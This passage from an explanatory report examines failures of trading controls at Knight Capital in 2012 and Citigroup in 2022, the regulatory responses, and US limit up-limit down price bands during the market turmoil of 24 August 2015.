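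Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while SMARS continued to trade. The staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

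### Why Knight's existing checks did not help

Most of Knight's automatic checks examined orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were harmless, so those checks had nothing to catch. The fault arose when SMARS turned the parent orders into child orders, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

A limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped the child orders, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares. SMARS had a price check that prevented orders from trading more than 9.5% away from the market price at the time the parent order arrived. The check did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were among these. Knight needed a check on the combined effect of many small orders, such as a limit on total exposure or a test for repetition. It also needed a check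 on short sales immediately before orders left the firm, because many of the faulty orders were short sales for which Knight had not located shares to borrow, a step US rules require.

Knight already used the necessary technique elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded preset profit-and-loss limits.

In the trade press, Flanagan (2012) partly blamed the focus of regulation, writing in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* that the pre-trade controls were aimed mainly at brokers' customers rather than at brokers themselves. This is wrong about the rule's scope, since the SEC had explicitly included brokers' own trading. But it is a fairer description of where the SEC expected the rule to make a difference, because the SEC had predicted that brokers' existing controls would often be enough for their own trading and for ordinary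 customer business.

When Knight reviewed its controls, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate quotes in the live market, losing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine how it would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

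The chief executive's certificate did not expose these gaps. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. Correct wording would have made little difference, because the review behind the certificate had not considered a fault in SMARS.

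### How exposure grows before a stop

The exposure that a faulty program builds up depends on how fast it trades and how long it takes to stop it:

E = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_act)

Here *E* is the exposure when trading stops and *r* is the rate at which the program adds to it. The three times are how long it takes to notice the problem, to decide what to do and to carry out that decision. In the SEC's $720 million example, *r* is $6 million a second and the total delay is 120 seconds.

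Knight built up long and short positions totaling $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.46 million a second. At this rate the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in 0.81 seconds.

| Time until trading stops | Exposure at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 0.81 seconds | $2 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million |
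| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

The true rate varied and was probably lower at first, when only one server had the fault. But even at an eighth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in 6.5 seconds, which might have been just long enough for a person to notice that something was wrong.

Senior staff noticed the growing position almost immediately after the open, so quicker detection would have made little difference. They spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and how to fix it. Removing the new code then exposed more orders to the fault, which increased *r* while staff were still trying to end the delay. A rule to disconnect SMARS first and investigate afterwards would have shortened the longest part of the delay. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

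A hard block that counts orders before they leave removes the delay from the calculation. Exposure cannot exceed the limit, because the firm never sends the order that would break it. With a block that counts only completed trades, exposure can exceed the limit by *r* multiplied by the time trade reports take to arrive. With a delay of one second, Knight would have overshot by about $2.5 million, which is more than the limit. A tool such as PMON, which lagged when trading was heavy, would have allowed the largest overshoot when the program was trading fastest.

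Connecting the $2 million limit to SMARS as a hard block would have stopped customers' legitimate orders along with the faulty ones, and SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. An unusual morning with no malfunction might also have triggered the limit, because the 33 Account held several kinds of positions. But a much higher limit could still have been useful. At Knight's average rate, a limit of $200 million would have stopped the orders after 81 seconds.

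Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. If it had stopped after one minute and lost the same proportion, it would have lost around $10 million. The true figure would probably have been lower, because selling a smaller position usually moves the price less.

### Kill switches at the exchanges

After Knight's failure, the industry returned to the idea of controls at the exchanges. In September 2012 an Industry Working Group of exchanges, brokers and investors proposed to the SEC that each exchange limit every member's "Peak Net Notional Exposure", where net notional exposure is the money value of a firm's trades after offsetting purchases against sales. The group wanted several independent and overlapping checks because no single safeguard would work in every situation. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reported a related proposal for a kill switch that would halt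 a broker's activity on an exchange when the broker's trading volume exceeded a threshold.

*Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that by December 2012 exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic were starting to introduce safeguards such as kill switches. In February 2014 Nasdaq announced a switch that would cut off a member's trading when it breached preset limits (Better Markets, *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors*, 2014). In a survey of futures brokers reported by Markets Media, every firm that replied had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders.

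An automatic switch at the exchange has a clear advantage over one inside the firm, because it does not depend on the firm's staff to understand the fault or on its systems to work. Michael Chin made a similar point to Flanagan a week after Knight's failure, arguing that the monitoring system must sit outside the trading system so that one failure cannot disable both. Chin's company sold kill switches, but PMON's delays on 1 August support his argument.

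If an exchange had offset all of Knight's purchases against all of its sales, it would have calculated a net exposure of only $350 million, about a twentieth of the total. It would have recognised the scale of the problem only by calculating the net position in each share separately and then adding up the sizes of those positions.

An exchange also sees only the trades on its own market. Suppose each exchange cuts off a member at $100 million. At Knight's average rate, a faulty program that used one exchange would reach the limit in about 41 seconds. The DTCC's *NSCC Market Risk Controls Industry Report* counts 17 US stock exchanges. If the program spread its orders evenly among them, it could trade for about eleven and a half minutes and build up $1.7 billion before the switches stopped it. Lower limits would reduce this figure but also cut off healthy firms that do most of their trading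 on one exchange.

DTCC can see a firm's trading across many venues because it owns NSCC, the clearing house that processes trades between US brokers. In a report written in 2021 or later, DTCC still recommended exposure limits at each exchange and argued for additional mandatory controls. The industry had evidently not fully carried out the working group's 2012 proposal.

### What a stop can cost

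Stopping a firm's trading can create a new risk, because many trades are meant to be hedged by another trade. For example, a market maker might buy $10 million of shares and then sell index futures of the same value to protect itself against a general fall in prices. If a kill switch stops it when it has sold only $4 million of futures, $6 million of its shares are unhedged. A 3% fall in the market would then cost it $180,000, even if its program had been working correctly.

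A kill switch at a single exchange can make the imbalance worse. If the stock exchange cuts the firm off but the futures exchange does not, the firm's program may keep trading futures without being able to trade the matching shares. The stock exchange could still allow orders that reduce the firm's risk, but it would need to know the firm's positions on other markets to recognise them, because the same sale can reduce one firm's risk and increase another's.

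The stop also cancels quotes that other traders rely on. Other firms can replace those quotes in a calm market, but in a crash, cutting off a large market maker could remove some of the last buyers, much as happened when firms paused their own trading on 6 May 2010.

For a program like Power Peg, these costs are trivial beside the losses from letting it run. They matter more when nobody is sure there is a fault. Someone may then have good reason to hesitate before pressing the switch, but the exposure keeps growing while they do. The FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, told the CFTC that kill switches could be an effective last resort but were "not a panacea", and that firms should use them only in extreme events. It preferred localised pre-trade controls, which can detect unusual activity in a small part of a firm's trading and stop it without shutting down the rest.

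### Enforcement since Knight

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to let an independent consultant review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in 45 minutes, so the loss was a far stronger warning to other brokers.

More recent findings concern brokers that have checks but set them too loosely. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found firms that set unreasonable capital and credit limits or failed to document why their limits were reasonable.

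A 2026 settlement shows how loose a limit can be. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 for weak controls between November 2021 and April 2026. The problems began at the broker Cowen, and most of that period came before Cowen and TD Securities merged in December 2024. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* evidently describes the same case, though it does not name the firm, and gives the limit settings.

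Cowen had set its volume check at 500% of a stock's average daily trading over the previous 20 days. If a stock normally traded 1 million shares a day, the check would have let through an order for 4.9 million. The firm later reduced the limit to 30%, or 300,000 shares in this example. For shares priced above $50, its price check allowed orders up to 5% away from the market during regular hours, while the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. An order could therefore pass the firm's check and still produce a trade that the exchange might consider clearly erroneous. Cowen had also failed to apply the price check to orders that clients amended electronically.

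Other checks were soft blocks, which traders could override. Until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing these overrides, so its supervisors could not reliably tell whether traders had good reasons for dismissing warnings.

The two accounts disagree about the firm's history. FX News Group reports that neither Cowen nor TD Securities had a relevant disciplinary record. According to FindKnowDo, whose account is much more specific, Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory organisations in September 2023 over the same volume limit and lack of review, and had assured them that it had fixed or was fixing the problems. The exchange found that it had not fixed them, and treated this as an aggravating factor. If FindKnowDo is correct, the firm went almost two more years without a proper review of overrides, and paid a total of $225,000 to settle this case and a similar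 one. A fine of that size gives a large broker little financial reason to tighten its limits, especially if tighter limits would block orders its clients want to place.

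## Citigroup in May 2022: limits that a person could override

Loose limits and unreviewed overrides, as at Cowen, contributed to a much larger accident at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Automatic blocks immediately stopped more than half of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the basket.

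Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on the morning itself, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before it.

### A number in the wrong field

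It was a public holiday in Britain, but most European markets were open. A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, a global share index. The deal would leave Citigroup with a position that lost money if share prices fell, so the trader set out to hedge by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European ones. A spreadsheet tool that could work out the individual share orders was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly in PTE, the desk's order management system.

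PTE accepted the size of a basket either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. The index, which covered Europe without the UK, stood at $7,684.40. PTE produced orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries. Both regulators put the orders' total value at $444 billion, although multiplying the number of units by the index level gives nearly $446 billion.

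The trader checked the value in only one of the several fields that displayed it. That field multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

### 711 warnings in one box

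PTE had two hard blocks and several soft ones.

| What PTE checked | Hard block | Soft block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Number of shares in each order | 200 million | None listed |
| Each order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | None | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |

At 8:56 a.m. all the resulting messages appeared in a single box of 711 lines, of which 65 concerned hard blocks and 646 soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader could scroll through the rest 18 at a time but did not have to. The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the list.

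The most useful warning would have been the one about the basket's total value, which was 4,440 times the soft limit. But PTE couldn't calculate that value without the missing data feed, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (wave notional is the system's term for a basket's total value). According to the PRA, the warning was also at the bottom of the list.

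The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second box then correctly showed the total value of the other 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

So much got through because the hard blocks applied to each order separately. The average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times that size. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth $1.27 billion, which was still below the limit.

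Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The block would have stopped the entire mistaken basket, which was 111 times that amount, but Citigroup had never added it to the version of PTE that London used. A hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have cancelled every order. London had such a block, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the firm's execution algorithms.

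### Fourteen minutes of selling

The orders then went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data or closed markets. At 8:56:40 it began to execute the other 284, worth $189 billion. The trader had selected an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading, aiming for the volume-weighted average price. The algorithm worked as designed, and its slow schedule limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of what it had received.

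Within six seconds, CitiSmart had generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was short of staff and on leave that day. At 8:48 it had handed the monitoring over to a desk that mainly handled outside clients' orders. That desk did not pass on the alerts, although its monitoring system linked all 284 to a single trader. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop, phoned other Citigroup desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

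A second team monitored all of the firm's markets for disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed a problem at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The risk screen should have shown a position of $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed one of $800 million that would gain if they fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader returned to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

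Citigroup sold at an average rate of about $1.7 million a second, so it would have passed the intended $58 million in 34 seconds. Roughly three-quarters of the 14-minute delay came before the trader knew anything was wrong, and the remaining three and a half minutes were spent finding the error and cancelling. At Knight Capital, most of the delay came after staff had noticed the problem. A person can easily read an alert and cancel an order in 14 minutes, so inattention to the alerts was a bigger obstacle at Citigroup than the algorithm's speed.

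Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI Europe ex UK index was just over 4% below its previous close. The drop lasted only a few minutes. The regulators say that it "coincided" with Citigroup's orders and do not say how much of it the orders caused. Some of the drop may have happened earlier in the morning, since the FCA measured it from the previous close. But the timing, on a holiday when fewer people were trading, makes it very likely that the orders caused a large part of it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

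### How blocks and warnings performed

The incident tested automatic blocks and warnings on the same set of orders.

| Control | Did someone have to pay attention? | Orders it stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE | No | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings in PTE | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Final confirmation box | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection by CitiSmart | No | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspension by CitiSmart during trading | No | 242 | $163 billion |
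| Alerts to two monitoring teams | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. The warnings and alerts did not block any orders, and the trader cancelled the remaining ones only after looking at a different screen for another reason.

These totals somewhat overstate how well the automatic controls worked. The seven rejections were unrelated to the size of the orders. Most of the suspensions came from a limit on how fast orders generated messages, and CitiSmart had already sold some of the shares in almost all of those orders. Staff could also have released the suspended orders.

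One automatic control in CitiSmart suspended an order if the share's price had moved more than 15% since the order arrived. It applied to only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the Covid pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since.

Blocks can also fail without anyone noticing. When Citigroup switched off a redundant check in its order router in January 2021, a software bug also disabled a check for duplicate orders. Four months later the router generated about 600 orders a second in one company's shares, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because Citigroup's monitoring depended on alerts from the disabled check.

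Elsewhere in the firm, traders could change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed a maximum value in a price-quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases. They did not know that each change needed a committee's approval, and they never asked for it.

An earlier incident may explain why the trader ignored the warning box. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk closed the box and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. That trader explained that the box appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see a warning many times a week for trivial reasons naturally stop reading it. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored overrides of soft blocks in PTE, so managers had no good way to find out how often traders dismissed warnings, or why.

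Soft blocks are still useful because a client may legitimately want to trade 30% of a stock's daily volume, and a hard block at that level would prevent it. But a soft block relies on the judgement of the person who has just entered the order, who usually believes it is correct. On 2 May, that person had already checked the value and seen the expected number.

### What the European rules required

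The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Its detailed requirements for firms that trade using algorithms are in a technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

RTS 6 requires a firm to block orders that fall outside a set price range or exceed a maximum value or number of shares, and to limit the number of messages it sends. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, and only after the risk management function verifies the decision and a designated person authorises it. These rules allow unusual but legitimate orders without leaving the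 decision to the trader who wants to place them.

Each firm must also have a kill switch (the standard calls it "kill functionality") that covers every venue it uses. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

The European Commission requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market, and to get approval from someone senior management has appointed, before introducing the algorithm or substantially changing it. The firm must set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many securities it can trade and on how many venues. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months, and must assess its own compliance. The risk function writes a report on that assessment, internal auditors examine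 it, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.

While the firm is trading, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. People must then act as soon as possible, but the standard sets no specific deadline for them.

Citigroup had something in place for most of these requirements.

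| Requirement | What Citigroup had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | A $2 billion hard block on each order | The limit was far too high, and no hard block covered the whole basket |
| Immediate cancellation | A way to cancel the basket in PTE | The trader needed several attempts |
| Alerts within five seconds | 284 alerts in the first six seconds of trading | Nobody acted on them |
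| Independent monitoring | A separate team with its own software | The software filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts |
| Testing | Tests of the controls within each system | Nobody tested an order's path from one system to the next |
| Regular review | A yearly review of mandatory limits | The list of limits omitted PTE's price and daily volume checks |

The table is a comparison with RTS 6, and not all of its entries are legal findings. The regulators based their cases on broader requirements in their own rulebooks for skill and care, sound risk management and effective trading controls.

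The gap in testing mattered because each system worked more or less as its designers intended. PTE let traders override soft blocks, and CitiSmart carried out the orders it received. A tester who deliberately overrode the warnings on an absurdly large basket and followed the orders through CitiSmart towards the exchanges could have seen how little there was to stop them.

### Repairs and fines

Within 11 days Citigroup had introduced the $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and applied the 95% volume block to orders that used its algorithms. It also cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. Most of these changes copied an existing control or adjusted a setting, so technical difficulty does not explain why Citigroup had not made them earlier. The new basket limit is still loose, at nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade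 and almost three times the amount that Citigroup sold by mistake.

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The total of £61.6 million was larger than the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

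The FCA based its fine on the £480.8 million of revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. This method gives firms a strong reason to extend a safeguard to their other offices as soon as one office adopts it. The PRA gave weight to its repeated criticism of Citigroup's controls since 2018, though it accepted that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found.

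### What supervisors have found since

The incident also led to a wider review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators. According to The TRADE's *European regulators launch pre-trade algorithmic trading supervisory action*, the regulators first sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms. In January 2024 ESMA announced a fuller review of how firms set their limits, how they use hard and soft blocks, who oversees the controls and what happens when a firm outsources trading outside the EU.

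ESMA's common supervisory action (CSA) on pre-trade controls finished in July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that implementation and governance often differed between firms and were not always robust. This conclusion is too general to show how many firms had gaps as serious as Citigroup's.

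ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also should not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting a large order into smaller ones. The risk and compliance functions should take part in any change to the limits.

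For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making traders take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This might well have helped on 2 May, because retyping the order would have given the trader another chance to notice which field the number was in. ESMA also wants a cluster of soft warnings to alert monitoring staff. But Citigroup's monitoring staff were already sent plenty of alerts, and another would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

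In its briefing, ESMA asks firms to check both the original order and the smaller orders that an algorithm makes from it. Firms should also keep a running total so that a looping algorithm cannot exceed the original amount, a check that Knight lacked in 2012. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of a machine-learning system can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

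In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and supporting documents, then asked for more data and held meetings on particular points. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

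The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand them well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms from outside relied on the supplier's simulations. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure that two of the firms made progress. It had made no further data requests since the review.

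The findings are encouraging about this group of firms, but ten is a small sample, and we can't infer much from it about large banks like Citigroup. The review also relied heavily on the firms' own documents, which may not reveal the kind of failure that happened on 2 May. In November 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors criticised other aspects of its electronic execution business but concluded that its automatic pre-trade checks and its monitoring of the resulting alerts were working effectively. Eighteen months later, the electronic execution desk was covering for absent colleagues when the 284 alerts arrived.

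## Price bands for single shares: the US system and 24 August 2015

When a firm's own controls let a bad order through, as Citigroup's did, the venue can still refuse to carry it out at an extreme price. US exchanges do this with a shared system of price bands called limit up, limit down. It covers almost every listed share and exchange-traded fund and applies on all venues, which stops orders from moving to another exchange and trading at a worse price there, as orders in Accenture did in 2010.

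The exchanges first responded to the Flash Crash by pausing trading for five minutes in any share whose price had moved too far too fast. The pause came after the extreme trade, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed price bands that would prevent such trades. The bands began as a pilot in April 2013, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made them permanent.

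### How the bands move

Central data processors calculate each share's band during the trading day and send it to every venue. They start from a reference price *R*, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and go a fixed percentage *p* either side:

lower band = R × (1 − p), upper band = R × (1 + p)

NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, an earlier version of the rules, explains how the reference price changes. A new average replaces the current reference price only if the two differ by at least 1%, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. The day's first reference price is normally the listing exchange's opening price.

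The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the body of exchanges and FINRA that runs the system, gives the current percentages.

| Previous closing price | Large companies and actively traded funds (Tier 1) | Other shares and funds (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

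In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double for Tier 1, and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or less.

Like CME's moving band, this one can fail to stop a long slide. If a price falls steadily by *g* percent a minute, the five-minute average lags it by two and a half minutes, so the price is about 2.5*g* percent below the average. The 1% rule can widen that gap by up to one percentage point. A steady fall therefore has to be roughly 1.6% to 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. A share that fell as the E-mini did on 6 May 2010, by just over 5% in four and a half minutes, would probably have stayed within the band.

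### A $40 share, second by second

Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $40.00 at noon, which gives a band from $38.00 to $42.00. A faulty program tries to sell 20,000 shares at any price above $37.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The program sells to the best buyers, starting at $39.98 |
| 12:00:01 | It has sold 15,000 shares, the last of them at $38.00. The next buyer is offering $37.60, which is outside the band, so no venue may make that trade |
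| 12:00:01 | The other 5,000 shares go on sale at $38.00. The lowest selling price on any venue now equals the lower band, and a "limit state" begins |
| 12:00:01 to 12:00:16 | Anyone may still buy at $38.00. The processor stops updating the band |
| 12:00:16 | If any of those shares are still on sale at $38.00, the listing exchange pauses trading on all venues |
| 12:05:16 | The listing exchange tries to reopen the share with an auction |

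If buyers take all 5,000 shares by 12:00:09, or the program cancels its order, the limit state ends and trading continues. The processor immediately calculates a new reference price. An average price of $39.40 over the previous five minutes would give a band from $37.43 to $41.37.

If the pause goes ahead, the auction can set a price outside the old band. A reopening price of $37.20 would become the new reference price, with a band from $35.34 to $39.06. If the share really is worth less, the auction lets its price fall, whereas a fixed floor at $38.00 would only stop people from trading.

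Most limit states end within the 15 seconds. The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 11.1 pauses for every 100 limit states. The figures don't separate limit states that ended because an order found a buyer from those that ended because the sender withdrew the order, so they don't measure how often the system prevented harm.

If the highest buying price is below the band but the lowest selling price is still inside it, a seller has nobody to sell to, yet no limit state begins, so trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange may pause the share, but somebody has to decide to do so. There were just over a million such cases in 2025, about a third of them in the first 15 minutes of trading. The LULD Operating Committee considers them much less significant than limit states, because they only show that buying and selling prices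 are far apart.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The system had its first severe test on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces part of the SEC staff's research note about that day. E-mini futures fell to their 5% limit before the stock market opened and did not trade between 9:25 and 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

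Many other securities fell much further. Shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes. Trading volume in exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), was more than five times its usual level in most size groups, while the quantity of orders waiting near the current price was down by more than 90%.

The bands triggered 1,278 pauses in fewer than 500 securities. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, according to the research note cited in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. The ICI, the US fund industry's trade association, noted that some pauses came within a minute of a security's opening or reopening.

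In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) tried to explain which funds paused. They studied 926 ETFs, excluding leveraged funds and those with gaps in their data. Of these, 231 paused, and 180 of them first paused before 9:45, when the bands were twice their normal width. The economists compared each fund's trading that morning with its trading on the four previous Mondays.

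Funds in the top quarter for growth in volume were 7 times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was 5 for loss of waiting orders. The best predictor was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500, with a ratio of 21, presumably because investors in a hurry to get out of US shares sold the funds that represented them. A fund's size, usual dollar volume and usual order book depth did not predict pauses, so an investor could not have avoided the trouble simply by choosing a large, busy fund.

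Their model also correctly sorted all 20 very similar US share funds into those that paused and those that did not. This perfect fit is less impressive because the model used four variables to sort only 20 cases after the event.

### How funds came apart from their contents

An ETF holds a basket of securities and trades like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps its price close to the value of the basket. If a fund's shares trade at $80 while its holdings are worth $100 per fund share, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the matching holdings and collect most of the difference. Large dealers can complete the trade by exchanging fund shares for the underlying holdings.

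The trade needs both markets to be open and their prices to be believable, and on 24 August market makers often had neither. When a fund paused, nobody could buy it, even though most of its holdings continued to trade. When some of the holdings had paused or not yet opened, a market maker could neither be sure what the fund was worth nor sell everything needed to hedge it. The New York Stock Exchange, which used a partly manual opening on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, though their shares were trading on other venues. SEC chair Mary Jo White, quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

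Late openings can't fully explain the volatility. InvestmentNews pointed out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, even though all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

Reopening rules then slowed the recovery. Most ETFs were listed on NYSE Arca, which limited how far a reopening auction could move the price from its level before the pause. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports the SEC staff's finding that these narrow limits restricted the rebound and may have caused further pauses. Suppose the fund above stops at $80, each auction can raise the price by at most 5%, and the upper band then allows another 5%. The first auction raises the price to $84, and trading takes it to $88.20, where it pauses again. The second auction raises it to $92.61, and trading takes it to $97.24, where it pauses a third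 time. Only the third auction can reach $100, after at least 15 minutes without trading.

The direction of the pauses fits this explanation. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. For much of the morning, a system meant to stop people from selling too cheaply was preventing others from bidding prices back up.

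The market-wide circuit breaker also failed that morning because its input was out of date. It depended on the official S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing price for any New York-listed stock that had not yet opened there. The index fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% needed to trigger a halt, while the holdings of SPY, valued at current prices, fell by 8%. The stale data therefore prevented a 15-minute halt, although a halt might well have done more harm than good, since SPY was recovering by 9:40.

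### Changes to openings and reopenings

The first fix changed the reference price for shares and funds that open without a trade, which had been the midpoint of the first quotes. If the first buyer offered $10 and the first seller asked $50, a $40 fund began the day with a reference price of $30, and an ordinary trade at $40 was outside its band. Amendment 10, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced that midpoint with the previous closing price. Hughes (2017), in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change, with the largest drop in the first half hour of trading and among Tier 2 securities. A calmer market could explain some of the drop, but its timing and pattern make the amendment a convincing cause, which would mean that most of the earlier pauses came from poorly chosen opening reference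 prices.

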